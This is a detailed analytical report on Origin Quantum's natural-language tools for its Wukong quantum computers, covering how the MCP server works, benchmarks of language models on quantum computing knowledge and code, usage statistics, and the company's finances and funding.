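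To choose a device, the assistant next calls a tool that lists the chips the account can use, with each chip's number, name, size and operational status. It then calls the sampling tool with the circuit, a device number ("20" in Origin's example) and 1,000 shots, the default.

The server forwards the request to Origin's cloud and gets back a task number. The circuit may not have run yet, so the assistant has to keep checking the task's status, which can be pending, running, done, failed or cancelled. Once the task is done, another call fetches the results.

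The results label each outcome with a hexadecimal (base 16) number. Two qubits have four possible labels. The table's last column reuses the invented but typical figures from the introduction and splits the 57 stray results between the two wrong outcomes.

| Outcome | Label | Perfect machine | Noisy machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0x0 | about 500 | 478 |
| 01 | 0x1 | 0 | 31 |
| 10 | 0x2 | 0 | 26 |
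| 11 | 0x3 | about 500 | 465 |

Readout errors alone could explain most of the stray results. If the electronics misread each qubit 3% of the time, they would get exactly one of the two wrong in 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 5.8% of shots, putting about 58 of the 1,000 shots in the middle two rows. Turning 00 into 11 takes two misreadings in the same shot, which would happen less than once in a thousand shots. Gate errors and decay also produce stray results.

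Some errors don't show up in these counts. If noise changes the Bell state from (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 to (|00⟩ − |11⟩)/√2, the outcomes are still 00 half the time and 11 half the time. The share of stray results therefore understates how often errors occurred.

The quantum chip is used only briefly. Its gates take about 100 nanoseconds per run, or a tenth of a millisecond for a thousand runs, though reading and resetting the qubits takes longer. Ordinary computers do the rest, from interpreting the user's sentence to counting the outcomes.

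### Estimating an average

Many applications need an average rather than a list of outcomes. A chemist might want the average energy of a simulated molecule, and a hybrid algorithm needs a score to improve. The quantity to average is an "observable". If measuring an observable O on a state |ψ⟩ gives the value oₖ with probability pₖ, its expectation value, or average over many runs, is

⟨ψ|O|ψ⟩ = Σₖ oₖpₖ.

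The simplest observable, Z, has the value +1 if a qubit gives 0 and −1 if it gives 1. Z0 Z1 multiplies the values for two qubits, so it is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. The average of this product is 1 for a perfect Bell state. With the noisy counts above, the estimate is (478 + 465 − 31 − 26)/1,000 = 0.886.

Observables can also be weighted sums, such as 0.5 × Z0 Z1 − 0.3 × X0, one of Origin Quantum's examples. Measuring X0 means applying a Hadamard gate to the first qubit and then measuring it as for Z. In a Bell state, X0 is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so its average is 0 and the sum is 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 × 0 = 0.5. Because Z and X need different measurements, the service chooses them itself, and the estimation tool requires a circuit without any `MEASURE` lines.

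The estimation tool has no argument for the number of shots, and the results listed in its description include no margin of error. This is an important gap because the typical error in estimating X0 is about 0.03 with 1,000 shots and about 0.01 with 10,000. A user who sees one circuit score 0.52 and another 0.50 can't tell from these numbers whether the difference is real.

Batches make it easier to compare versions of a circuit. The introduction's example of a hybrid algorithm adjusted an angle θ until the probability of measuring 11 reached 80%. In that circuit the average of Z0 is cos θ, so the target average is −0.6. An assistant could submit versions with angles of 90°, 110° and 127° in one batch, with Z0 as the observable, and pick the one whose average is closest to the target. For a long series of such steps, an ordinary program would be faster and cheaper than a conversation with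 an assistant.

The server can pair several circuits with several observables in two ways. The "product" rule makes every combination, so three circuits and two observables give six estimates. The "zip" rule matches two lists one to one, in order. If the user lists circuits 0 and 2 and observables 1 and 0, the rule pairs circuit 0 with observable 1 and circuit 2 with observable 0, giving two estimates.

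Origin Quantum presents this as "multi-objective quantum decision making", with each circuit as a strategy and each observable as an objective. The name overstates what the server does. It returns a list of averages, without weighing the objectives or choosing a strategy. In the company's example with three circuits and two observables, every circuit would score 1 for the first observable and 0 for the second on a perfect machine. The example therefore shows how to call the tools but gives no reason to choose one strategy over another.

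### What can go wrong

A wrong circuit can run without any warning. If the model puts the Hadamard gate on the second qubit instead of the first, the controlled-NOT never flips anything, because its control qubit is always 0, and the second qubit gives a random result. The circuit is valid, so the task finishes normally, but the qubits don't become entangled. The counts would look odd to someone who knew what to expect. An unwanted Z gate after the Hadamard is harder to catch, because it produces the state with the minus sign but leaves the ideal counts unchanged. Estimating X0 X1 would expose this error, since the average is +1 for the intended state and −1 for the other.

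Running small circuits on a simulator first would catch both mistakes. None of the nineteen tools is a simulator, but QPanda3 includes several, and an assistant that can run Python could use one of those.

The user has little control over which qubits run the task. QPanda3's ordinary Python interface reports each qubit's lifetime and error rates, recommends groups of good qubits and lets users specify which qubits to use, according to OriginQ's *Quantum Cloud Computing*. But the MCP tool that describes a chip returns only its number of qubits, connections, gates and operational status, so an assistant that relies on the server can't tell good qubits from bad ones.

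The same applies to the automatic steps that caused problems for Chen and colleagues on Wukong-180 in November 2026. OriginQ lists qubit assignment, circuit optimisation and readout correction as on by default in the Python interface, where a user can turn each one off. OriginQ's *pyqpanda3* advertises "configurable mitigation" as a feature of the October 2026 release. The MCP tools have no arguments for these settings. If the service behind them uses the same defaults, which seems likely, an assistant would get the inflated signals and missing gates that Chen and colleagues found, with no way to prevent them.

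OriginQ warns that jobs for a real chip may wait in the queue for a considerable time and that chips become unavailable during calibration and maintenance. Its sample program checks whether a job has finished every two seconds at first, then gradually slows to once a minute. A language model does nothing between replies, so many assistants will stop checking until the user writes again. The assistant then needs the task number to resume checking. If it loses the number, it can find the job in the server's list of recent tasks, but if it forgets to look, it might submit the same job twice.

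The number that identifies a set of circuit–observable pairs probably doesn't last as long, because the server keeps these sets only for the current session. Both kinds of number do fit the current version of the protocol. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), MCP no longer has its own sessions, and a server that needs to remember something between calls issues an identifier that the client sends back as an ordinary argument.

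Even correct results leave room for misreading:

- The label 0x10 means sixteen, or 10000 in binary. An assistant could take it for the outcome 10.
- The values can be probabilities or counts, so the same outcome might appear as 0.478 or 478.
- In the sample output of OriginQ's *Quantum Cloud Service*, the rightmost digit belongs to qubit 0. Someone who reads from the left would assign the results to the wrong qubits. A Bell state wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both of its expected outcomes read the same in either direction.
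- Origin Quantum's description of the ready-made Bell circuit states that the outcomes 01 and 10 never occur. On real hardware they do. An assistant that trusts the description could report normal noise as a fault.

OriginQ advises users to treat the API key like a password. One of the account tools accepts the key as an argument, so a user might paste it into the conversation, which would send it to the company that runs the language model. Putting the key in the host's configuration file is safer, but Cursor keeps that file inside the project folder, where a user could accidentally publish it with the code.

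The assistant can spend the account's credits, as can anyone else who has the key. The server has no tool that estimates a price or shows a balance. According to OriginQ, a batch could hold up to 200 circuits on the 72-qubit chip. At the default of 1,000 shots per circuit, a single tool call could run 200,000 shots. Whether the user has to approve the call first depends on the host application and its settings.

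### Comparable interfaces

Other companies connected AI assistants to quantum computers in this way before Origin Quantum did. IBM's collection of MCP servers was public in a Qiskit repository by November 2025. By December, Kipu Quantum, which has its own quantum software platform, was offering a server for submitting jobs in plain language. Glama's *SpinQit MCP Tools* describes a simpler tool from SpinQ, another Chinese manufacturer, that sends circuits to SpinQ's cloud. *Giving Claude Direct Access to Quantum Hardware* describes a small project that connected Claude Code to processors on the Quantum Inspire platform.

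The core functions of IBM's server for running circuits are sampling, estimation and job management, much the same as Origin's. According to PyPI's *Qiskit IBM Runtime MCP Server*, it also provides calibration data and searches that data for the best chains of qubits. Origin's tools lack these features. IBM Quantum's *Qiskit MCP Servers* lists separate servers for documentation and circuit compilation.

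Some services offer access to several manufacturers' machines. Conductor Quantum's *Introducing Coda MCP* describes a single server that covers computers from IBM, AQT, IQM, IonQ and Rigetti, along with a simulator. The US company qBraid is the most careful with money and passwords. Users of its *MCP Server* sign in through their account instead of copying a key. The assistant can estimate costs, and qBraid instructs it to show the user the estimate before submitting a paid job.

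UnitaryLab 2.0, which the Shanghai company Youshu Quantum Technology unveiled on 15 May 2026, is more ambitious. A user describes a mathematical or engineering problem, and AI agents choose the algorithm, schedule the computing resources, run the job and plot the result, as Kong (2026) reported in *Chinese AI lets everyday users command quantum computing with natural language*. With Origin's server, the user or whatever language model they have connected chooses the algorithm. That choice is the hardest of these steps to get right, and a user who doesn't understand quantum circuits would struggle to notice a bad one. Youshu calls its product the world's first agent-driven quantum computing platform, but that depends on what counts as a platform, since general-purpose assistants could already send jobs to IBM's machines.

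Origin's server gives assistants a standard way to reach the company's own machines. It also includes the pairing tools, though repeated calls to the estimation tool would produce the same averages. People could already reach those machines with QPanda3, and an assistant that can write and run Python can use that toolkit directly, with its simulators, calibration data and correction settings. The server is most useful with an assistant that can call tools but can't run its own code. Even then, someone has to install Python, run a setup script and obtain a key before the first conversation.

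## Origin Brain and how well language models know quantum computing

Origin Brain, which Origin Quantum launched alongside QPanda3 Runtime MCP, answers questions about quantum computing. General-purpose assistants do too, so a specialist model is only worth using if it is more accurate, cheaper or more private.

### What is public about Origin Brain

According to the World Internet Conference's copy of the announcement story, Origin Brain gives researchers, educators and developers "efficient and accurate intelligent knowledge services" that make the field easier to learn and work in. The story contains no sample question or answer.

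Origin Quantum's home page presents the company's cloud as one platform for learning resources, programming tools and quantum computers. That would be the natural place for Origin Brain, but the page doesn't mention it. Several other basic facts are missing from the announcement story and the home page:

- which existing model Origin Brain builds on, if any
- how many parameters it has
- what text the company trained it on
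- whether it looks up documents before it answers
- whether it can write programs
- how it scored on any test

Another Chinese quantum company, 国光量超, disclosed a little more about Xenomi, a family of language models for quantum research that it released in August 2026. According to Guangming Online's *国光量超发布玄幂大模型，将量子算法融入模型决策任务之中* (2026), the company further trained an open-source model on its own dataset. Xenomi uses an optimisation method based on quantum annealing for some short decisions, such as whether to search a database or the web. The developers say this cut the wait for such decisions to a twentieth. They also say Xenomi understands the field more reliably than mainstream open models, but the article gives no scores to support this.

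### Further training and retrieval

One way to build a specialist assistant is to fine-tune an existing model on textbooks, papers, documentation and example programs. This stores the new knowledge in the model's weights, so students get answers in the field's notation and developers get code in the right format without pasting in a manual. The model can also be small enough to run on a university's own computers, which keeps unpublished work private.

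*Revisiting Quantum Code Generation* (Novo, Bastidas-Jossa et al., 2026) cites an early success. Further training on material about IBM's Qiskit toolkit raised a 20-billion-parameter Granite model's score on a set of Qiskit programming tasks from 20.8% to 46.5%. Its score on ordinary Python tasks fell only slightly, from 38.4% to 36.6%.

The weakness of this approach is that the model's knowledge is limited to its training text. When a toolkit changes, the model keeps generating the old commands until someone retrains it. It also can't reliably identify which document a fact came from.

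The usual alternative is retrieval, which leaves the weights alone and works as follows:

1. A program splits the documents into short passages and turns each into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. When a user asks a question, the program makes an embedding of the question and finds the passages closest to it.
3. It adds those passages to the question, and the language model answers with them in view.

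The company can update the documents the same day a toolkit changes, and a student can check the answer against the passage. But the search may fetch the wrong passage or miss one that matters. If a developer asks how to write a loop in OriginIR, for example, the search might find the description of loops and miss the warning that QPanda3 doesn't support them. The assistant could then cite a real manual page for a program that can't run.

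Novo and colleagues found that adding more text didn't reliably improve the answers. They got the best results with only four passages, and ten or more made the answers worse. Qiskit's documentation alone brought no consistent improvement. Adding the toolkit's core source code raised scores by one to four percentage points, but also adding the code of four related packages lowered them again.

A company can combine further training with retrieval, and nothing public shows which of them Origin Brain uses.

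### Tests of knowledge

*Quantum-Audit* (Afane, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 general language models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about quantum computing. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 84.0% correctly, and GPT-5.2 Pro came within a quarter of a percentage point of that score.

Researchers wrote half of the questions. Language models drafted the other half from published papers, and experts checked the drafts. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.4% on the researchers' questions and 89.6% on the model-drafted ones. The models that drafted questions came from the same three companies as the top scorers, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. The leading models scored over 90% on basic concepts but under 75% on the security of quantum computers, where the research is recent and sparse.

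Human experts averaged 74.6%, but they answered only 30 of the questions. A slightly easier or harder selection could have moved that average by several points, so the test doesn't firmly establish that the models know more than experts.

A further 350 questions contained a false premise. One asked which optimisation technique works best given that Shor's algorithm gives an exponential speed-up for all NP-complete problems, a large class of hard problems that includes many in scheduling and routing. The correct response is to reject the premise, because Shor's algorithm factors numbers and solves the related discrete logarithm problem. No model responded correctly to more than 65.7% of these questions. Students are the most likely to ask such questions and miss the mistake when the answer repeats it.

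Afane and colleagues also tested five "research" or "agent" modes, in which the assistant searches outside sources and reasons for longer. Scores on 500 questions rose by 6.7 points on average, and the highest was 85.6%. This is some evidence that searching helps, though the longer reasoning may account for part of the gain. For three of the models, the "before" score is identical to the score on the full set of 1,000 expert-written questions, so the before and after scores may come from different sets of questions.

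*QuantumBench* (Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) tested language models, without search or tools, on 769 questions from university courses, each with eight possible answers. Only 60 of the questions concern quantum computing. GPT-5 did best. Models that reason step by step generally did much better than those that answer at once, and even a low reasoning setting helped considerably. An assistant set up to reply instantly may therefore answer less accurately than its underlying model could.

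Both tests predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so their top scores are probably lower than a current model would get. Neither includes questions in Chinese, which matters for a product from Hefei. In *Quantum-Audit*, four leading models averaged about 70% on questions translated into French and Spanish.

### Tests of working programs

Programs are easier to grade than explanations, because a computer can run them. The most common test, Qiskit HumanEval, has 151 tasks. In an easy one, the model must write a function that returns a circuit with a given number of qubits. The grading program calls the function with the number 3 and checks that it returns a three-qubit circuit. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of tasks that a model solves in one attempt. If a model tries a task five times and succeeds three times, the task counts as 0.6.

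In *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap*, Seefried, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on this test and a harder version, with five attempts per task. Their October 2026 results include three models further trained on Qiskit (Mistral-Qiskit, Qwen-Qiskit and Granite-Qiskit) and one system that uses retrieval (Quantum RAG).

| Model | Kind | Standard version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | General | 98.7% | 63.8% |
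| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 97.6% | 58.1% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | General, open weights | 95.1% | 28.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | General | 70.7% | 56.0% |
| Mistral-Qiskit | Further training | 67.2% | 23.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | General, open weights | 65.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen-Qiskit | Further training | 53.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | General | 46.5% | 24.1% |
| Quantum RAG | Retrieval | 41.3% | 8.5% |
| Granite-Qiskit | Further training | 20.5% | 11.4% |

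The best general models have clearly overtaken the specialist models. Novo and colleagues' best result on the standard tasks was 85.4%, from Claude Opus 4.6 with retrieval and up to five chances to repair its code. Seven months later, GPT-6 Astra beat that score without retrieval or chances to repair its code.

Size explains part of the gap. The specialist models have between 8 and 24 billion parameters, and the leading general models are probably much larger, so the table doesn't show that specialist training is useless. The Granite experiment compared a model before and after specialist training and showed a large gain, but newer general models have improved by more than that.

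The standard version is also no longer a good test. Gemma-3-4B, a small general model, beat GPT-5 on it by almost 19 points but solved almost none of the hard version. The tasks are public, and Novo and colleagues warn that the models' training data may have included them or similar tasks. Scores also depend on the settings. GPT-5 scored 60.3% in their run and 46.5% in Seefried and colleagues' run on the same benchmark.

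To reduce the risk of leaked tasks, Seefried and colleagues wrote 96 new ones that resemble small research projects. On the five topics graded by running the code, Granite-Qiskit and Qwen-Qiskit scored zero. Seefried and colleagues suspect that these models failed to produce complete output in the required form, so the zeros don't necessarily show a lack of knowledge. GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 4.0% on one topic to 94.1% on another. Its score on the second topic was initially zero because the grading program checked for quantities that the instructions never mentioned.

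Older scores have similar problems. Guo, Wang and Zhao (2025) concluded in *QuanBench* that models still had limited ability to write quantum programs. Seefried and colleagues inspected the benchmark's current grading software and found that it could pass a wrong program without running the tests and fail a correct one because a library was missing.

#### What retrieval and repair add

Novo and colleagues compared the same models with and without help on the 151 standard tasks. Retrieval raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 68.9% to 70.9% and GPT-5's from 60.3% to 64.2%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 69.5% to 64.9%. Every model improved when it could run its program, read the error and try again. Opus 4.6 reached 80.8% with one repair.

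The model made those repairs using error messages from the benchmark's own tests, which a student with a new problem does not have. The student would still get an ordinary error message for a misspelt command or the unsupported loop, but not for a circuit that runs and computes the wrong thing.

Retrieval probably helps least with Qiskit, because it has so many public examples. *QuanBench+* (2026) tested models on matching tasks in three toolkits. Gemini 3 Pro solved 59.5% in Qiskit, 54.8% in Google's Cirq and 40.5% in PennyLane. After feedback from running the code, it solved 73.8%, 76.2% and 66.7% respectively. None of these tests covers QPanda3 or OriginIR, which have fewer public examples than Qiskit. Unaided models may well do worse with them, and a good manual might help more.

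A general assistant may already be enough for coursework in Qiskit. *ChatGPT Solves All Tested Qiskit Homework Assignments* (2026) reports that ChatGPT solved every assignment it was given. These were complete assignments that could include a notebook, a prescribed output format and written reflections.

### From a problem to a quantum program

Even correct code is of little use to someone who doesn't know which quantum algorithm suits their problem. *C2|Q⟩* (Ye, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses the algorithm automatically. The user must supply an ordinary Python program or a structured description of the problem, not free prose. For Python input, a small language model sorts the problem into one of ten families, including factoring, arithmetic and several network problems. The system then extracts the data, builds a circuit, recommends a quantum computer, runs the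 job and translates the result back into the terms of the problem.

One of the sample inputs is a network of four points in a row, numbered 0 to 3, each joined to the next. The task is to choose as many points as possible with no two joined. A standard way to prepare this for a quantum computer is to give each point a variable x that is 1 if the point is chosen and 0 if not, and to minimise

−(x₀ + x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + 2(x₀x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₃).

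Each chosen point lowers the total by 1, and each joined pair among the chosen points raises it by 2. Choosing points 0 and 2 gives −2, the minimum. Adding point 3 raises the total to −3 + 2 = −1. With one qubit per variable, a parameterised circuit can search for strings of zeros and ones with low totals.

Ye and colleagues tested how well the system classified programs and built circuits from them. They also compared its hardware recommendations across nine machines from five companies, for circuits of up to 56 qubits. Finally, they used a simulator to run the whole process on 434 Python programs and 100 structured descriptions, and tried one representative case on two real quantum computers.

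The full run was measured by how often the process reached the end. Ease of use was measured by the lines of code and decisions that the system saved compared with writing the program by hand, which is a reasonable stand-in but doesn't involve watching anyone use it. Neither measure shows that a quantum computer was worth using. A useful adviser would tell the user that anyone can solve the four-point network by looking at it.

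### Would a specialist beat a general model?

Given the same documentation, a leading general model would probably answer more accurately than Origin Brain. The specialist models that outsiders have tested did worse than the best general models, even when the general models had no documentation. This evidence is weaker for questions about QPanda3 and OriginIR, which these studies did not cover. Origin Quantum also has material that others lack, such as support requests and internal notes, and training on it could give Origin Brain an advantage on questions about the company's own machines. Origin Brain might also be cheaper or handle Chinese technical terms better.

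A fair test would need about 400 new questions in Chinese and English, written by people outside the company. Some would cover general concepts, some would contain false premises, and others would ask for QPanda3 programs. The testers would run these programs on a simulator and check them with hidden tests. Experts would grade the written answers without knowing which system produced them.

The testers would give every question to Origin Brain, to a leading general model without the company's public manuals, and to the same model with them. If Origin Brain beat the general model only when that model lacked the manuals, users could do just as well by giving the manuals to their usual assistant. If Origin Brain still won when the general model had them, its training or private material would be improving its answers. If one system was right and the other wrong on a fifth of the 400 questions,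 the gap between their scores would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a lead of 5 points or more would be unlikely to be due to chance.

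## How much the machine is used, and who pays for it

Origin Quantum publishes running totals of Wukong's remote visits and completed tasks. A visit is one access to the cloud service or its pages, so someone who returns ten times adds ten visits. A task is a job that a user submits.

The April 2026 total of 47 million is a count of visits, though some outlets reported it as users. The Chinese unit, 人次 ("person-times"), counts the same person again at every visit. *'Origin Wukong' Ushers in China's Quantum Computing Era*, an article by 吴, 洪 and 林 from the machine's first months, uses this unit in its original text. The machine had also completed fewer than a million tasks by April 2026, so if it had 47 million users, about 98% of them would never have run anything.

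The table combines the figures from 吴 and colleagues, the April announcement, Global Times in May and Zhang in June.

| Date | Visits | Countries | Tasks | Machines covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three months of 2024 | over 8 million | 120 | about 180,000 | 72-qubit Wukong |
| April 2026 | 47 million | 163 | – | 72-qubit Wukong |
| 9 May 2026 | about 50 million | over 160 | over 900,000 | 72-qubit Wukong |
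| 15 June 2026 | over 49 million | 192 | over 1 million | Wukong "series" |

The first row is less reliable than it looks. The Chinese version of the same article reports only 5.11 million visits, from 117 countries, and 169,000 tasks. If the English version used later totals, the extra 2.9 million visits brought only 11,000 more tasks. The reported number of countries also rose from 163 to 192 in eight weeks, which is odd for a service that had been open for over two years, so the company probably changed how it counts.

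### Tasks per day

In the first three months, users submitted about 2,000 tasks a day. From early April 2024 to 9 May 2026, the total grew by about 720,000 tasks, or roughly 950 a day. By May 2026 there had been about 55 visits for every task.

All these inputs are rounded. "Over 900,000" could mean 999,000, which would raise the later rate to about 1,070 a day. The early total may also include use up to late April 2024, when the Chinese article appeared, which would put the early rate nearer 1,600. In either case, use slowed after the opening months. This isn't surprising, because access was free for a limited time at the start and a new machine attracts curious people.

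A task count doesn't show how large the circuits were, whether a job ran on the chip or on a simulator, or whether the result was useful to anyone. It also doesn't show how busy the chip was. Suppose each shot takes a fifth of a millisecond, most of it spent letting the qubits settle back to 0. At 950 tasks a day, the chip would work for about three minutes a day if every task were a single circuit with 1,000 shots, and for more than ten hours if every task were a full batch of 200 such circuits.

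### What the company sells

Besides cloud access, Origin Quantum sells chips, control electronics, software and teaching materials, according to 东方财富网's *本源量子完成近30亿融资 估值210亿 刷新业内纪录* (2026). It has delivered complete quantum computers and runs education programmes with nearly 100 universities, as The Quantum Insider's *Origin Quantum Launches Wukong-180 Quantum System* reported. Several companies and public institutions have installed its Origin Rock encryption software, which is designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers.

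In 2025 the company made what it calls China's first overseas sale of home-grown quantum computing power. The reports of the sale don't include the buyer or the price, so the sale shows that someone abroad was willing to pay, but not how much demand there is.

The best-known partners are Ping An Bank, the grid operator China Southern Power Grid and a national aviation research institute. 中金在线's *中国量子计算“一哥”本源量子完成近30亿融资、估值210亿* (2026) calls these relationships "deep cooperation", which could mean a large contract, a joint study or a free trial.

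Origin Quantum isn't listed on a stock exchange, and the firmest figures for its finances come from a company that bought a small stake. Shanghai Holystar, which is listed, had to explain the purchase to its own shareholders. Holystar's filing of August 2025 gives these figures for Origin Quantum:

| | 2024 (audited) | January–March 2025 (unaudited) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 99.4 million yuan | 28.6 million yuan |
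| Net loss | 34.2 million yuan | 17.9 million yuan |
| Net assets at end of period | 971 million yuan | 953 million yuan |

The company's revenue in 2024 was about US$14 million, but the filing doesn't break it down by product. Users ran roughly 430,000 tasks that year, so even if all the revenue had come from those tasks, the average task would have brought in about 230 yuan, or a little over $30. The real figure must be far lower, since the company also sells hardware and gave some computing time away.

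The company lost more than half as much in the first quarter of 2025 as in all of 2024. At that rate, its net assets would still have covered about 13 years of losses, though not all of those assets are cash. The company therefore had enough money to keep Wukong running, but it wanted much more to build the next machines.

### State investors and the planned listing

In June 2026, Origin Quantum raised nearly 3 billion yuan, about 30 times its 2024 revenue. A state-owned arms group, 中国兵器集团, put in 500 million, and the technology investor 中科创星 put in 450 million. The provinces of Shandong, Jiangxi and Henan and the city of Qingdao also took part through their investment companies. The money is mainly for a pilot production line for quantum chips, meant to match IBM's, and for the next superconducting computer.

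证券时报's *估值达210亿元，合肥量子计算独角兽，“争分夺秒”冲刺IPO* reports that Hefei has backed the company since its first funding round in 2017, and that the city's similar bets on display panels and memory chips paid off. More than 30 quantum companies are now located along one road in the city's high-tech zone.

The June investors valued the company at 21 billion yuan before adding their own money, about three times the 6.9 billion or so at which Holystar had bought its shares ten months earlier. The new valuation was more than 200 times the company's 2024 revenue. There is no sign in the task totals that use of the machine also tripled. Investors were paying for quantum computing's potential and its importance to the state.

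In September 2025 the company began formal preparations to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, which specialises in technology companies. In July 2026 it raised its registered capital from 30 million to 360 million yuan. A month later, 金融界's *刚刚，合肥诞生一个超级IPO* (2026) still described the company as a likely candidate to become China's first listed quantum computing company. That article was about another Hefei firm, CIQTEK, which makes quantum measuring instruments. CIQTEK's shares opened more than 430% above their issue price on 11 August, so investors were keen to buy into the sector.

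According to 东方财富网, the June round took 30 days, so it began within weeks of the April announcement and at about the time Wukong-180 went online. Guo Guoping, who presented the AI news as director of the provincial laboratory, owned 21% of the company in August 2025. If later share issues didn't dilute that stake, it was worth about 4.4 billion yuan at the June valuation. The university's asset management company held another 13%, and Guo Guangcan held 8%. This doesn't make the claims false, but it gives everyone behind them a financial interest in how investors read the words "AI computing capabilities".

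A listing would also settle some of the open questions, because a prospectus has to break revenue down by product and describe the main customers.

### The five-year plan

China's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for a general-purpose quantum computer that works reliably despite errors, and for specialised ones that can be scaled up. 刘怡鹤 (2026), in *借力科创板政策红利 量子计算愈发“吸金”*, links this goal to the pattern of investment. State investors, from national funds and central state-owned companies to provinces and cities, dominate the large funding rounds.

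The stock exchange has made it easier for these investors to get their money back. A 2026 revision of the STAR Market's listing rules named quantum technology a strategic industry, which gives quantum companies a clear category to apply under. One investor 刘 interviewed took this as a sign that regulators would accept companies with high costs, long development times and no profits yet.

Chinese quantum companies raised 3.2 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025. By late June the total had reached 14.68 billion yuan in 53 rounds, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Mobilizes New Capital and Regulations to Supercharge Quantum Computing Infrastructure* (2026). Origin Quantum's round accounted for about a fifth of that total.

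### US restrictions and domestic suppliers

The United States has restricted China's access to quantum technology in three ways. In May 2024 the Commerce Department put 22 Chinese quantum organisations on its Entity List, which requires a licence for exports to them. In September 2024 it added export controls on quantum equipment, including the dilution refrigerators that superconducting chips need. An October 2024 Treasury rule bars Americans from certain deals involving Chinese quantum computers or their critical parts. The second and third measures cover the whole Chinese industry, so they restrict what Origin Quantum can buy and whose money it can accept.

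The effect on refrigerators was drastic and began before the 2024 rules. China imported 60 of them in 2021 and 53 in 2022. Only four purchases of imported machines appeared in public tenders in 2023, and China imported none in 2024. The British manufacturer Oxford Instruments cancelled £13.3 million of Chinese orders. These figures come from a stock exchange filing by the accounting firm 致同会计师事务所 (2026) about a Chinese supplier of low-temperature equipment. The supplier had to justify its rapid growth, so it had a reason to stress how completely its foreign competitors had left, but the cancelled British orders also suggest that they withdrew.

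Origin Quantum now makes its own refrigerators, along with chip design software and control electronics. It worked with an institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group to develop a connector for the cables that carry signals to the cold chip without letting in heat. The company describes Wukong-180's four main systems as fully self-developed, while 中金在线 reports that over 80% of the technology and equipment is under domestic control. Both can be true if the company designs every system itself but still buys some parts or production tools from abroad.

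The restrictions probably help the company's business, at least inside China. They raise its costs and cut off American capital, but they also remove foreign competitors and give the state a strong reason to keep funding a domestic supplier, even if few people use its cloud.

### Rival companies

Origin Quantum has the highest valuation of China's quantum computing companies, but QuantumCTek, also in Hefei, may sell more. People's Financial News' *QuantumCTek* (2026) reported that the company's quantum computing revenue rose 112% in 2025 to 120 million yuan. That exceeds Origin Quantum's total revenue for 2024, though a fair comparison would need Origin's 2025 figure. QuantumCTek has been publicly traded for years, mainly as a maker of secure communication equipment, and made a small profit in 2025.

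Two companies that compute with light are also preparing to go public. QBoson, in Beijing, raised 1 billion yuan in March 2026 and registered its listing plans on 6 July, according to C114通信网's *玻色量子启动IPO辅导* (2026). TuringQ, in Shanghai, followed in August. Its revenue was 500,000 yuan in 2022, but it took orders worth more than 100 million yuan in 2025, and investors value it at over 7 billion yuan. 和讯网's *中科大博士放弃英国绿卡回国造光量子芯片，要IPO了* (2026) also describes TuringQ's programming framework for quantum AI and its cloud, which divides work between quantum and ordinary processors. Origin Quantum is therefore not the only company selling quantum computing and AI together.

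Some newcomers have made the combination their whole business. The entrepreneur Liu Qingfeng and the Tsinghua University physicist Zhai Hui launched 量智开物 in the same month as Origin Quantum's announcement. Zhai described four lines of work to 中国证券报 (2026):

- AI algorithms that help quantum computers grow and correct their errors
- AI agents that run quantum experiments automatically
- measuring instruments that use quantum effects for sensitivity and AI to reduce noise
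- quantum algorithms that give AI more computing power

Only the last of these uses a quantum computer to do work for AI. Liu expects the combination to become an important support for general AI within ten years, a much longer timescale than "gained" suggests in the headlines about Wukong.

In October 2026, a state-backed developer in Hangzhou opened a service that rents out quantum and AI computing together. It connects existing Chinese quantum processors to software from China and abroad, and doesn't build its own chips. ChinaTechNews' *Hangzhou Launches Hybrid Quantum-AI Computing Platform to Drive Commercial Tech Deployment* (2026) mentions a university team that used the service to improve the design of optoelectronic devices. The team used "quantum-inspired" machine learning, which usually means running algorithms based on ideas from quantum physics on ordinary computers, so this early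 success may not have needed a quantum chip.

Customers can choose from several Chinese services, including Youshu's UnitaryLab, which also takes requests in plain language. A conversational interface is easy to copy, so it is unlikely to protect Origin Quantum's business for long.

### Ease of use and demand since April

The developers justify the April tools by arguing that quantum computing has too few users because it is too hard to use. A chemist or bank analyst may have a suitable problem but not want to learn OriginIR. If an assistant writes the circuit and Origin Brain explains the result, they argue, more people will try the machine, and some will find uses worth paying for.

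The task totals are consistent with increased use but don't prove it. They rose from over 900,000 on 9 May to over 1 million on 15 June. If the totals were exactly 900,000 and 1 million, users submitted about 2,700 tasks a day, almost three times the earlier rate of 950. But the May total could have been anything up to a million. At the earlier rate, users would have added about 35,000 tasks in those 37 days, so a May total of 965,000 would have reached a million with no increase in use.

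The June total also covers the whole "series", which by then included Wukong-180. Quantum Computing Report (2026) credited the million tasks to the 72-qubit machine alone, but the statement Zhang quoted doesn't. Any real increase might have come from people trying the new chip.

Visits are a better guide because the company gave totals before and after the launch. They grew from 47 million in the April announcement to over 49 million in mid-June. Allowing for rounding, that is between 18,000 and 54,000 visits a day, compared with an average of about 56,000 a day from January 2024 to April 2026. So visits did not surge after the launch, unless the June figure was out of date. But someone who works through an AI assistant may never open the company's website, and the published totals don't show how many tasks arrived that way.

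The slowdown after the first months of 2024 also counts somewhat against the theory. Wukong was no harder to use in 2025 than when it opened, yet people submitted about half as many tasks a day. Price and novelty seem to have mattered at least as much as convenience.

For experienced users, the obstacle may be reliability. Chen and colleagues encountered faulty qubits and misleading automatic corrections on Wukong-180, problems that a simpler interface would not have prevented.

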